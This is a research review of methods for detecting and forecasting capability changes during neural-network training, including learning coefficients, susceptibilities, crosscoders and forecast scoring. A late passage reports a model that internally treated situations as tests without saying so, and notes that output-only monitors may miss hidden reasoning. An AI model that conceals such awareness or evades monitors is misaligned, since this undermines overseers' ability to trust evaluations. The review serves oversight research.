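Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, applied the method throughout the training of a language model with only 3 million parameters. Their nβ was about 21.7, so noise that raised the loss by 0.5 nats on average would give an estimate of about 11. They ran 20 separate chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint. This took about 200 hours on one A100 GPU. Using fewer chains later cut the time to about 2 hours on a TPU. The compute required seems to grow roughly in proportion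 to the number of weights.

The definition of the LLC requires w* to be a minimum, but at a typical checkpoint in the middle of training, the loss can still fall in some directions. The noisy weights can drift in those directions to points where the loss is lower than at w*, which makes the estimate too low or even negative. Hoogland and colleagues prevented this with a strong pull towards w* and got stable estimates. They say that why the procedure works is an open problem, and suggest that it may measure the LLC of a different loss surface, one that does have a minimum at the current weights.

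*From Global to Local* (2025) points out that, even at a true minimum, this kind of sampling has been found to work empirically but has no theoretical guarantee. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* therefore relies on the order of the estimates, such as which of two attention heads is more complex, but not on their exact values.

As with effective rank, an LLC alarm level set for one run would be hard to apply to another. When Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum, its LLC was lower.

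### When a rival solution takes over

The theory of sudden change comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of weights. It gives every possible setting a probability and revises these probabilities as samples arrive. The free energy of a region of weights is lower when the region holds more of the total probability. For a large number of samples n, it is approximately

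F ≈ nL + λ ln n,

where L is the loss at the best point in the region and λ is the LLC there. Both a high loss and a high LLC count against a solution, but the penalty for loss grows much faster with n.

Suppose the learner currently favours a simple solution, and a second solution has a loss 0.01 lower and an LLC 10 higher. The second solution's advantage from its lower loss is 0.01n, and its disadvantage from its higher LLC is 10 ln n. These are equal at about n = 9,100.

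| Samples | Rival's advantage from lower loss | Rival's disadvantage from higher LLC | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 80.0 | 89.9 | about 19,000 to 1 for the present solution |
| 9,100 | 91.0 | 91.2 | about even |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 92.1 | about 2,700 to 1 for the rival |

The switch is abrupt although both terms change smoothly. Calculating when it will happen requires the loss and LLC of the rival solution, but the estimation method explores only weights near the present ones. The present solution's LLC is the same at 8,000 samples as at 1,000, so the LLC of the favoured solution would stay flat until the switch and then jump by 10. In this idealised case, the LLC changes only when the transition happens and provides no advance warning.

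Knowing the rival only roughly would not be enough either. If the true difference in LLC were 12 instead of 10, the switch would come at about 11,200 samples.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, predicted a switch between solutions in a network small enough to solve mathematically. The network compresses six inputs into two numbers, then tries to recover them. One solution arranges five of the inputs as a regular pentagon and ignores the sixth, and another arranges all six as a hexagon. The pentagon has an LLC of 7 and a loss of 0.069, and the hexagon has an LLC of 8.5 and a loss of 0.048. Chen and colleagues predicted a switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 samples. When they sampled from the Bayesian distribution, they found it between 600 and 700. The two-term formula is less reliable with so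 few samples, because constants that it leaves out can matter. This is a real success for the theory, but the prediction depended on knowing both solutions beforehand.

### Samples are not training steps

In the formula, n is the number of samples, but a developer wants to know at which training step a change will come. Ordinary training also moves one set of weights in small steps. A Bayesian learner can shift its probability to a distant region as soon as that region is better, but a network's weights have to move there gradually and may meet a barrier of high loss on the way.

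Chen and colleagues also trained the network in the ordinary way on 1,000 samples, more than enough for the Bayesian learner to prefer the hexagon to the pentagon. They saw several sudden drops in loss, including one from a square to a pentagon, but never a switch from the pentagon to the hexagon. They conclude that there is "no *necessary* relation" between transitions in the Bayesian learner and transitions during training.

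They do propose a weaker link, that every transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart. Most of the transitions they observed fit this, and for two the analysis was inconclusive. Even if the proposal is right, a Bayesian transition need not occur in training, so a forecaster who could list all the Bayesian transitions would still have to find out which of them will occur.

For grokking, the analogy is weaker still. A network that groks trains on the same examples throughout, so n is fixed and cannot pass a critical value. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, therefore do not treat sample size as training time. They use the LLC to compare the memorising and generalising solutions, and treat the timing of the move between them as a question of training dynamics.

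### Two small transformers, stage by stage

Hoogland and colleagues tested whether the LLC changes at meaningful moments in two transformers. One was a two-layer, attention-only language model, the kind Olsson and colleagues had used to study induction. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression. Each input was a list of example pairs (x, y) related by a hidden rule that differed from list to list, and the model had to work out the rule from the examples to predict the next y.

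They divided each training run wherever the LLC curve levelled off, and then looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure within each stage.

| Model | Steps | What Hoogland and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | predicts from the current token alone |
| Language | 900–6,500 | learns common sequences of three and four tokens and starts to use position |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | previous-token heads form |
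| Language | 8,500–17,000 | induction heads form and the model gets better at using context |
| Language | from 17,000 | no significant change |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | learns the best guess that ignores the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | learns to infer the rule from the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | gets worse on unusually large inputs, and many weights in the last normalisation layer go to zero |
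| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | the same collapse spreads to earlier layers |
| Regression | from 320,000 | no significant change |

Eight of the ten stages contain a change that people can describe. The first four language stages and all five regression stages recurred in five runs with different random seeds. The LLC also showed stage boundaries that other curves did not. In the regression model, the ordinary loss clearly shows only two of the four boundaries, and curvature measures show only one.

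The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the researchers drew the stages first and then searched them for changes with a range of measurements. At least one of these measurements will usually detect some change in a long stage of training. The two empty stages are also ambiguous, since nothing may have happened in them, or something may have happened that nobody thought to measure. The last stage split further in three of the five language runs, but the estimates late in training were too noisy for Hoogland and colleagues to draw a conclusion.

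The LLC also fell while the previous-token heads formed in the language model, and it fell strikingly in the third and fourth regression stages. Existing theory doesn't explain these falls well. In the standard account, a learner moves to solutions with a lower loss and a higher LLC, as in the worked example. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the regression model's output had stopped depending on many of its weights, which would leave those weights free to vary. For the language model, they suggest only a possible interaction between heads. An alarm triggered only by a rising LLC would therefore have missed the stage in which the previous-token heads, the best-known precursor of induction, formed.

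### The boundaries came afterwards

To find where the LLC levels off, Hoogland and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the estimates from the whole run. They then marked the points where the curve's slope against the logarithm of the training step was zero or close to it. The result depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the use of the logarithm and how close to zero counts as flat. Once these are fixed, the procedure needs no further human judgment, but it uses the later part of the curve to locate the earlier boundaries.

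A developer watching a run would not have that later part. When the LLC flattens, it might be about to turn or might be pausing before continuing in the same direction. The developer would have to wait for several more checkpoints to tell which, and by then the next stage would have begun. Howe classes this work as retrospective detection, and Barez and colleagues concluded in November 2026 that nobody had yet shown that the LLC can predict a transition before it occurs.

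One result hints that a measure other than the LLC can move before a transition. Induction requires a previous-token head and an induction head to "compose", meaning that the later head reads from the same directions in the model's internal state that the earlier one writes to. Hoogland and colleagues measured this overlap from the weights. They found that the heads of the eventual induction mechanism began to compose in the second stage, before step 6,500, and they describe this as preceding any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. Induction heads did not form until after step 8,500.

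The order of events within that second stage is less certain than this suggests, because some first-layer heads also began to attend more to the previous token during it. Anyone can compute the overlap for every pair of heads, but the researchers knew which pairs to look at because they had identified the heads later in training. Composition began within a stage rather than at one of its boundaries, so the LLC did not mark its start either.

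The LLC might still have provided an early sign of induction heads, because it began to fall around step 6,500, some 2,000 steps before the stage in which they formed. The same stages appeared in all five runs, so the fall came first each time. But previous-token heads were forming during those 2,000 steps, so the fall probably reflected a change already under way. Showing that the fall is a precursor would also require checking that it doesn't happen in models that can't form induction heads.

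### What a global LLC can miss

Hoogland and colleagues make a good case for the LLC as an "unsupervised" alternative to progress measures, because it can reveal a change even when no one understands the mechanism. But they expect only "macroscopic" changes, such as learning to use context, to be large enough to appear as separate stages.

The estimator's arithmetic suggests this limit could be severe. In theory, the LLC doesn't depend on how common a skill is. If a skill has ten weights of its own, each with a quadratic effect on the loss, it adds 5 to λ whether it matters for one token in ten or one in a million. The estimate, however, does depend on how common the skill is. The skill in the earlier example matters for 1 token in 10,000 and lowers the average loss by 0.0003 nats. With nβ at 21.7, noise that completely undid that skill would add less than 0.007 to the estimate. By comparison,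 estimates made with different random seeds in the regression model had a standard deviation of about 4.

Rare skills are therefore about as hard to see in the estimated LLC as in the average loss. This may also partly explain why Billa, who tracked the LLC of a network learning eight tasks at once, found no distinct event before it learned each one.

### One head or one kind of text at a time

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* narrows the LLC to individual attention heads, particular kinds of text, or both at once. The researchers estimate the LLC of one head by adding noise only to that head's weights and keeping the rest of the model fixed. They measure how much a head matters for one kind of text by calculating the loss on that text instead of the full training mixture.

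They applied this to the same two-layer language models. The curves for different heads started out alike and gradually separated. A standard clustering method sorted the curves by shape alone, and the groups matched the heads' functions, such as attending to the previous token or performing induction. In the second layer, heads with a low final LLC tended to follow simple rules, while heads with a high final LLC had memorised more combinations of tokens.

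The most convincing result concerns two induction heads whose LLCs on the full training mixture were almost the same at the end of training, but one had a much higher LLC on computer code. The researchers inferred that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. When they disabled each head in turn, losing this one did more damage to predictions of patterns with punctuation and special characters. The researchers had used the LLC to predict correctly what the head did, but not when it would start doing it.

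The same approach led to the previously undocumented mechanism for common groups of tokens. The researchers used a one-layer model to generate text containing only the simpler patterns, and measured each head's LLC on that text. Starting around the stage when previous-token heads formed, these LLCs fell relative to those on ordinary text, and they changed differently in the two layers. This suggested that heads in different layers had started to work together on more complicated patterns, which other tests supported. So a change in refined LLCs can lead researchers to a structure they had not specified in advance, which most of the signals above have not done.

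The refined versions of the LLC can be more sensitive to a rare skill, but they are hard to use for forecasting. If a developer computed the LLC only on the tokens that need the skill, undoing the skill could add up to 65 to the estimate instead of 0.007, but the developer would have to know which tokens those are. Restricting the noise to single heads doesn't require this, but it produces a separate curve for every head, and a large model has thousands. The clustering also used entire training curves, and the labels for the heads came from their behaviour at the end of training. Susceptibilities, which measure how a part of the network responds to a slight change in the data, extend this approach, mainly to identify what is changing.

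### The LLC in grokking

Cullen and colleagues tracked the LLC while two-layer networks learned addition modulo 53, averaging the results over 100 random seeds. As the networks grokked, the LLC rose to a peak and then declined while accuracy on unseen sums climbed. The LLC curve closely followed the loss on the unseen sums, even though the LLC was estimated from the training sums alone.

That would be useful to a developer with no test data, but it is evidence that the learning coefficient moves with the transition rather than before it. A developer who had the unseen sums could measure the loss on them directly and learn about as much. The coefficient's peak is a better candidate for a warning, since Cullen and colleagues report that it came before the networks generalised. However, a peak in an average over 100 runs doesn't show how much notice a single run would have given, and nobody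 can recognise a peak until the curve has started to fall. Average curvature, an older and simpler measure, also peaked before the transition. The two measures diverged only after the networks had generalised, when the learning coefficient kept falling and the curvature began to rise.

The theory in the same paper supports a fall in the LLC less than the experiments do. For the network in the main experiment, which had 1,024 hidden neurons, the formulas give an LLC of at most 27,136 for the memorising solution and 80,896 for a typical generalising solution. Cullen and colleagues say that the second figure is a reference value and that a trained network's LLC may be lower. To have an LLC below 27,136, the network would have to use the equivalent of fewer than about a third of its neurons. The two formulas are also not quite comparable, because the one for memorisation treats the first layer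 of weights as fixed.

Runs with higher learning rates had a lower peak in the local learning coefficient and a shorter delay before generalisation. But a developer chooses the learning rate before the run begins, so it isn't clear that knowing the height of the peak would improve a forecast.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to explain the length of the delay. The idea comes from chemistry, where the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on an energy. If F_i is a network's free energy when it has only memorised and F_j its free energy after it has grokked, the proposed rule is

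delay ∝ exp(β_eff · (F_i − F_j)),

where β_eff is a constant that depends on the training settings. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, of which 168 grokked. A plot of the logarithm of the delay against the change in free energy gave a downward line that fitted the points poorly. Lakkapragada counts this as consistent with the hypothesis, but if β_eff is positive, the formula as written predicts an upward line. A second experiment, with 60 networks of the kind that Chen and colleagues studied, was inconclusive, because the slope changed direction with the method for detecting transitions.

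In chemistry, the relevant energy is the height of the barrier a reaction must cross, not the difference between its start and end. Lakkapragada lists a method for estimating such barriers as a goal for later work. Such a method might also help forecasters, but only if they could find the barrier before the network crossed it. The rule as tested can't be used for forecasting because it requires the free energy, and so the LLC, of a network that has already grokked.

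Unlike Xu's work on the commutator defect, none of these grokking studies gives a lead time for each run. Lakkapragada calculated LLCs only for the networks that grokked. Calculating them for the 332 that did not could have provided a false alarm rate, which would be just as valuable as lead times.

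## When something is changing, can anyone tell what?

A jump in the learning coefficient or the curvature can show that a network is changing, but not whether it is learning to count spaces or to find security flaws. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) note in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that such measurements cannot by themselves identify the computation behind a change. Researchers have two main ways to identify what is changing without a list of skills. They can group tokens by how parts of the network respond to them, or they can break the network's internal states into features and follow each feature across checkpoints. Both methods have found changes that nobody was looking for, but only after the changes had begun.

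### Measuring a susceptibility

A susceptibility measures how strongly one part of a network, usually an attention head, responds when one token in its context gets slightly more weight in the training data. Researchers don't have to change the data or retrain the model to find this out. They borrow a method from statistical physics and infer the response from random fluctuations, using the same kind of noise as in LLC estimation:

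χ = −Cov[φ, ℓ − L].

Here ℓ is the loss on that token, L is the average loss, and φ is how much the average loss rises when noise changes the head's weights. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if two quantities tend to rise together.

Suppose there are two equally likely noisy versions of a head. The first raises the average loss by 0.1 nats and the second by 0.3. The loss on one token rises by 0.6 nats in the first and 1.8 in the second, so ℓ − L rises by 0.5 and 1.5. The covariance is then 0.05 and the susceptibility is −0.05. The negative sign means that damaging the head raises the loss on this token more than average, so the head probably helps to predict it. A positive susceptibility suggests the head lowers the token's probability, for example by favouring a different token.

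Repeating the calculation for every head gives each token in context a vector with one number per head. Wang, Baker and colleagues explain in *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) that each number is also roughly the rate at which that head's refined LLC changes as the token becomes more common in the data.

### Why tokens predicted for similar reasons lie close together

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) derives the link between reasons and responses by splitting the training text into patterns. The text is represented as a table with a row for every context and a column for every possible next token, and each cell holds the probability of that token in that context. A singular value decomposition breaks this table into patterns, starting with the strongest. In one simplified example, a full stop can be followed by a capitalised word or a new line. One pattern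 is the average of the two continuations, and another is the contrast between them.

If s_k is how far pattern k explains why a particular token follows its context, and χ_k is the model's response to that pattern, then, in slightly simplified form,

χ = Σ_k s_k χ_k − constant.

The values of s_k depend only on the text, and the values of χ_k are the same for every token. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar values of s_k, so their susceptibility vectors are close together.

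The formula also limits how early the method can give warning. Suppose two tokens differ only in one pattern, with s = 0.8 for one and −0.8 for the other. The difference between their vectors is then 1.6 times the model's response to that pattern. Gordon and colleagues expect this response to be near zero until the model has some internal structure for the pattern, so the two tokens should start in nearly the same place and move apart only as the structure forms. Clusters of tokens can therefore reveal a structure only after it has begun to form. Noise in the estimates delays detection further, until the gap between the tokens is larger than the noise.

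### The spacing fin

Wang and colleagues applied the method to the two-layer, 3-million-parameter language model that Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages using the LLC. The model has 16 attention heads, so each token gets 16 numbers, one per head. They plotted the tokens at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900 with UMAP, a standard technique that places similar items close together on a flat map, and coloured them by eight categories, including word beginnings, numbers, brackets and spacing.

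At step 900, nearly 99% of the variation was along a single direction, in which all the heads helped or hindered a token together. The share left for finer distinctions grew from about 1% to 5% by the end of training, by which time the colours had separated into bands. The susceptibilities of tokens that follow induction patterns began to change slowly around step 2,000 and changed rapidly from shortly before step 10,000. The heads of the induction mechanism also began to compose around step 2,000, so the susceptibilities gave no clear advantage over inspecting the weights.

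Spacing tokens, such as spaces and line breaks, produced the unexpected result. Their average susceptibility started to shift around step 1,000, and by step 9,000 some of them had formed a separate cluster. The cluster later rejoined the other points but stuck out from them, so Wang and colleagues named it the "spacing fin". It consists mainly of spaces that come after other spaces. Tokens further out in the fin tend to follow longer runs of spaces, some of them hundreds long. Wang and colleagues infer that the model had developed a way to distinguish and count spaces. Hoogland and colleagues had described the same stages of training in terms of common token sequences and attention heads, and had not noticed this structure.

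The discovery relied on some earlier knowledge. One of the eight colours already marked spacing, which made the cluster easy to see, and three of the four checkpoints came at or near the ends of stages that researchers had identified from the completed run. The tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, also made spaces unusually prominent. But the overall layout developed much the same way in four runs with different seeds, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

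The susceptibilities at one checkpoint don't depend on later checkpoints, unlike POLCA's clusters or the LLC's stage boundaries. A developer could therefore have seen the cluster at step 9,000, but it would have been hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues cannot yet explain how the model counts spaces, and the counting doesn't seem to depend on a small set of heads. They also had no behavioural test for it, so we don't know when the ability appeared or how much warning, if any, the cluster would have given.

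*Patterning* (2026) provides some evidence that the fin reflects something the model learns from its data. One change to the training data at the start of a run stunted the fin, and another produced a similar fin for delimiters such as brackets. If changing the data can suppress the fin completely, runs with that change could serve as deliberately created negative examples.

### 510 clusters in Pythia-14M

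Gordon and colleagues moved on to a larger model, Pythia-14M, and replaced visual inspection with automatic clustering. They took 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 kinds of text, including code, legal documents and scientific papers, and linked each of the 780,000 tokens to those with the most similar susceptibilities. Their algorithm starts from a random token and searches for a group with low conductance, which is the fraction of the group's links that lead outside it. It then sets that group's tokens aside and starts again.

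Some of the 510 clusters separate different uses of the same token, such as asterisks for multiplication and for italics. Others group different tokens that play the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted over 90% of their members.

As a check, Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders. They counted a cluster as matched if some feature responded unusually strongly to its tokens and only weakly to those in other clusters. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match. This is good evidence that those clusters are real, because the two methods start from different measurements. The unmatched clusters are harder to judge, partly because the autoencoders came from a different model, Pythia-70M. Also, several features usually respond to the same token,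 whereas the algorithm puts each token in only one cluster. Some unmatched clusters could be structures that autoencoders miss, and others could be spurious.

The clusters also held together in larger models. When the links came from the susceptibilities of models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, their conductance was well below 1, compared with about 1 for random groups of tokens. But this test can confirm only patterns the smallest model had already learned. When Gordon and colleagues clustered the larger models' susceptibilities from scratch, they found only 241 to 358 clusters, although larger models presumably learn more patterns. They suggest that sampling gets harder and distances get noisier as models grow. This is a serious weakness for early warning, because an unfamiliar ability is most likely to appear in the largest models.

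LLC estimates and susceptibilities rely on the same kind of sampling, and Ji and colleagues describe a related problem with it in Pythia-1B. With standard settings, the noise moves each weight by several times its own size and changes what the model predicts, so the samples no longer describe the original model. A restraint can preserve the predictions, but if it is strong enough to do so, the samples mostly reflect the restraint and contain almost no information about the loss. Researchers have applied such methods to models with up to 9 billion parameters, but results at that size need more checking than those from the 3-million-parameter model.

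Rare skills are hard to detect here too. One of the smaller clusters, for dashes between phrases, had 60 tokens. A skill that matters for 1 token in 10,000 would come up about 78 times in a sample of 780,000, which might just be enough to form a cluster. A skill that matters for 1 token in a million would probably come up once or not at all, which is too few.

Gordon and colleagues analysed finished models, so their results don't show how early in training each cluster would have been visible. They found separate clusters for the parts of an HTML tag, such as the opening bracket, the tag's name and the closing tag, and predicting the later parts depends on the earlier ones. If the clusters form in that order during training, the first could give early warning of the last. But an observer would still have to know that a closing tag comes next, which is easy with HTML and much harder with an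 unfamiliar skill.

### One dictionary for several checkpoints

Crosscoders work with hidden states. They extend the sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each hidden state from a few features in a large dictionary. Researchers could train a separate autoencoder at each checkpoint, but feature 700 at one checkpoint would then have nothing to do with feature 700 at the next. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for all the checkpoints together:

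f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c x_c + b)

x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

Here x_c is the hidden state that checkpoint c produces for a given token. The list f gives the activity of each feature, and ReLU sets any negative values to zero. Each checkpoint has its own weights, E_c and D_c, and b and b_c are constants. Training adjusts these weights and constants so that the rebuilt state x̂_c is close to x_c while few features are active. Every checkpoint uses the same f, so a feature keeps the same position in the list throughout. The length of its column in D_c indicates how strongly it contributes at checkpoint c. If the length is 0.1 at one checkpoint and 0.9 at a later one, most of the feature appeared between the two.

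Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used this method to study how models with about a billion parameters learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. For one crosscoder, they combined Pythia checkpoints from 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to agreement at each checkpoint, and expressed this as shares of the feature's total contribution:

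| What the feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans" | 53% | 33% | 15% |
| Plural nouns for people | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0% | 18% | 82% |

Features that mattered early tended to detect particular words or endings, while later ones covered whole grammatical groups. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features shared by several languages replaced some that worked in only one.

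New features kept appearing in Pythia after 4 billion tokens, although accuracy on the agreement tests had levelled off. An alarm based on the number of new features could therefore have gone off without any improvement on those tests. The new features might have improved something else, but finding out would have required other tests.

Bayazit and colleagues already knew which ability they were studying. They used test accuracy to help choose the checkpoints, and selected features by how much they contributed to test performance. Comparing column lengths alone doesn't require a task, but they found that this made it hard to identify or interpret the features that mattered.

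*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted crosscoders to weights instead of hidden states, so it needed no text. It used the unembedding matrix, which scores the possible next tokens, from 32 checkpoints of each of four models. In three Pythia models, this matrix reorganised between about step 512 and step 1,600, or 0.4–1.1% of the way through training. OLMo-2-7B had a similar early peak, but it did not stand out clearly from chance.

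The crosscoder showed when the reorganisation happened but not what the matrix had learned. To find out, He and colleagues trained probes to recognise 35 categories of words from the WordNet database, such as nouns for animals. In Pythia-160M, the probes could recognise all 35 by step 1,000. The researchers therefore relied on a list of categories that people had already compiled to describe what had changed.

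He and colleagues also found that at training step 512, a probe could tell almost perfectly from Pythia-6.9B's hidden states whether a subject was singular or plural, yet the model's choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are" was no better than chance. In small models they trained themselves, raising the learning rate for the unembedding matrix alone closed a similar gap sooner, with little effect on the final loss. A test of a model's outputs may therefore date an ability later than a test of its hidden states, and how much later can depend on a training setting. The gap could provide some lead time, but only for someone who has labelled examples of the skill to train the probe.

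### Why these dictionaries cannot forecast

Both crosscoder studies included the final checkpoint when they fitted their dictionaries. This helps researchers trace a feature back to its beginnings, but it also means that the dictionary contains information from later in training. The formula for f sums contributions from every checkpoint, so even the description of an early hidden state depends on later ones. If a feature's column has a length of 0.02 at step 1,000 and 1 at the end of training, the feature is probably in the dictionary because of the later checkpoints. A developer at step 1,000 would not have that feature to watch, only a faint variation in the hidden states that a crosscoder that has to use few features would probably leave out.

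The choice of checkpoints can also change the description of what happened. In the main dictionary that He and colleagues fitted for Pythia-1B, 24% of the features peaked early and then decayed. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02% did.

A developer could avoid relying on later checkpoints by fitting a new dictionary after each checkpoint, using only those available so far. This could detect features that had just appeared. But dictionaries trained from different random seeds learn partly different features, so some features would look new only because the dictionary had been refitted. Refitting would also take a lot of computation, since Bayazit and colleagues needed roughly 12 hours on one A100 processor to fit a dictionary to three checkpoints of a billion-parameter model.

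### From a label to an ability

Once a new cluster or feature appears, someone has to look at examples and describe what they have in common. Gordon and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write the labels and then reviewed them by hand. Bayazit and colleagues wrote their own labels, based on the passages that activated each feature most strongly, and acknowledge that this involved some subjective judgment. They could not interpret some of the features.

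People and language models both have to describe a cluster with concepts they already know. This works well for prepositions and closing brackets. But a labeller might give an unfamiliar skill the nearest familiar label or dismiss it as noise. Bayazit and colleagues warn that people may not be able to understand every concept a model uses, and compare this to the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which found strategies outside traditional human knowledge of the game.

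Even an accurate label doesn't show that a model has an ability. "Spaces that follow other spaces" describes a group of tokens, but it doesn't show whether the model can indent a computer program correctly. To find out, a developer would have to use the label to predict the model's behaviour and test that prediction on new examples. They should also disable the labelled structure and see whether performance gets worse, because the model may do the task in some other way.

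The choice of test can also change the answer. Ji and colleagues tested Pythia-1B on strings of nested brackets, and it predicted the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. But 77% of its errors were opening brackets, which were also valid at most of the scored positions. When they compared only the four types of closing bracket, the model ranked the right one first at 86% of positions. Someone testing whether the model "matches brackets" could therefore report either 59.5% or 86%.

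They also tested how well the geometry tracks what each part of the model does. They first identified the bracket mechanism by intervening on the network. Then, for each of 144 attention heads and other components, they compared changes in curvature with changes in how much the predictions depended on that component. Across the 154 checkpoints, the median correlation was 0.51, but much of this came from a trend shared by the whole model. A change in curvature at one head is therefore only weak evidence that this head has taken on a new role.

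The developer also has to judge whether the ability matters. Most of the structures in these studies concern grammar, formatting and notation. A more worrying ability, such as planning an attack on a computer network, might depend on hundreds of clusters whose labels would each look ordinary.

### Translating internal activity into text

Newer tools produce descriptions directly from a model's internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to turn an internal state into text and another to reconstruct the state from that text alone. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true explanations, although the explanations became more informative during training. Anthropic used the method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6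 before its release and found cases in which the model internally represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) use another technique to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. They conclude that these concepts make up a small part of the model's internal activity and that much more of its processing is automatic. The technique could therefore miss a new skill that belongs to the automatic part, and induction may well be such a skill.

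Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain networks completely to work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so monitors that read only a model's outputs may miss more. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity.

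Tools that translate a model's internal activity are limited as early warning because they describe what the model represents while it processes a particular text, not everything it has become able to do. A developer could give the same prompts to successive checkpoints and compare the descriptions, but a new ability would show up in them only if one of the prompts called for it. The translator that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use also starts as a copy of the model it describes. If a checkpoint is too early to write coherent text, its copy would be a poor starting point, and a translator made from a later checkpoint might mistranslate the earlier model's internal states.

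## Do such warnings hold up when scored as forecasts?

Researchers usually support an early-warning signal by showing that it moved before a transition they already knew about. This doesn't show how often the signal would have moved without a transition, or how much notice it would have given. Howe scored warnings in two sets of training runs more strictly, much as meteorologists score weather forecasts. An alarm that needed no labels failed. An alarm for one named skill with a known precursor did well, although its first version failed a test designed to fool it.

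### The scoring rules

In Howe's scheme, a monitor reads the log of a training run as it grows and may sound one alarm. The event it tries to predict is the first time the model passes a fixed level on a test of the skill, and this level is the same for every run. Howe first used half of each run's maximum, but a stray value late in training can raise the maximum and change when the event occurs. An alarm after the event gets no credit for lead time, and a run in which the event occurs without an alarm counts as a miss.

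The false-alarm rate is measured on negative runs, in which the skill never appears. Some of these runs stopped too early, so an alarm in one of them may have been right. In others, the network learned a structure that blocks the skill. The clearest count of false alarms comes from Howe's manufactured negatives, in which the skill cannot form because the data or the architecture lacks something it needs.

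Howe chose thresholds on one set of runs, allowing at most 5% false alarms on that set, and required at least five negative runs in every set. Five is still very few, since a monitor that goes off in 40% of negative runs would raise no alarm in all five about 8% of the time. It takes 59 negative runs without an alarm to show with 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is below 5%.

The scheme also requires researchers to report correlation and lead time together. Suppose a skill arrives between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the run. An alarm that always sounds at step 5,000 gives 650 to 2,400 steps of notice, but it doesn't indicate which run will learn first, and it would also sound in every negative run. A rule that waits for the loss to plunge would put the runs in nearly perfect order and look excellent on correlation alone, but only because it detects a change already in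 progress.

Finally, Howe fixed every constant and published it before the runs for the final tests existed, then scored those runs once.

### Thirty runs that learned induction

For the main experiment, Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages, changing only the random seed. The distance between a passage and its repeat varied, so the models could not rely on position and had to learn induction. The event counted as having occurred when a model had an advantage of at least 2 nats on repeated text in two consecutive tests. Howe also trained 15 models as manufactured negatives, ten on the same language without repetition and five with only one layer.

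The alarm went off when a first-layer head's score for attending to the previous token reached 0.10. Howe compared it with an alarm based on the training loss, using the loss threshold that worked best in hindsight.

| Alarm | Rank correlation with the event | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token score reaches 0.10 | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss falls to 2.077 | 0.977 | 50 steps |

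The warning from the head had a lead time of about 15% of the time to the event. The loss alarm came as late as 25 steps after the event. Howe had planned to compare the two rules by correlation alone, but reports that this was a mistake. The models' gradual early improvement at copying did not predict timing (correlation −0.03).

The previous-token alarm did not go off in any of the 15 negative runs. Howe had expected the head to form even without repetition, but the head was not useful in this language because the current token was enough to predict the next one.

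*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) presents an earlier method that predicts the timing from settings such as batch size and context length. The method would therefore predict the same timing for all 30 runs, and it would not be far off, since the slowest run took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest. The alarm forecasts the modest variation that the settings don't explain.

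Howe also attached a margin of error to each forecast, using a method called split conformal prediction. Each forecast put the event 975 steps after the alarm, and Howe used the errors in the first 15 runs to set a margin that should cover the event in 90% of similar runs. The intervals were about 300 steps wide and contained the event in all 15 of the other runs. By comparison, the events in all 30 runs were spread over 1,750 steps.

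The fixed rule then passed two blind tests. The interval contained the event in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition in the data, and in 9 of 10 runs with a new artificial language of the same type. The rule produced no false alarms in the three negative runs of either test.

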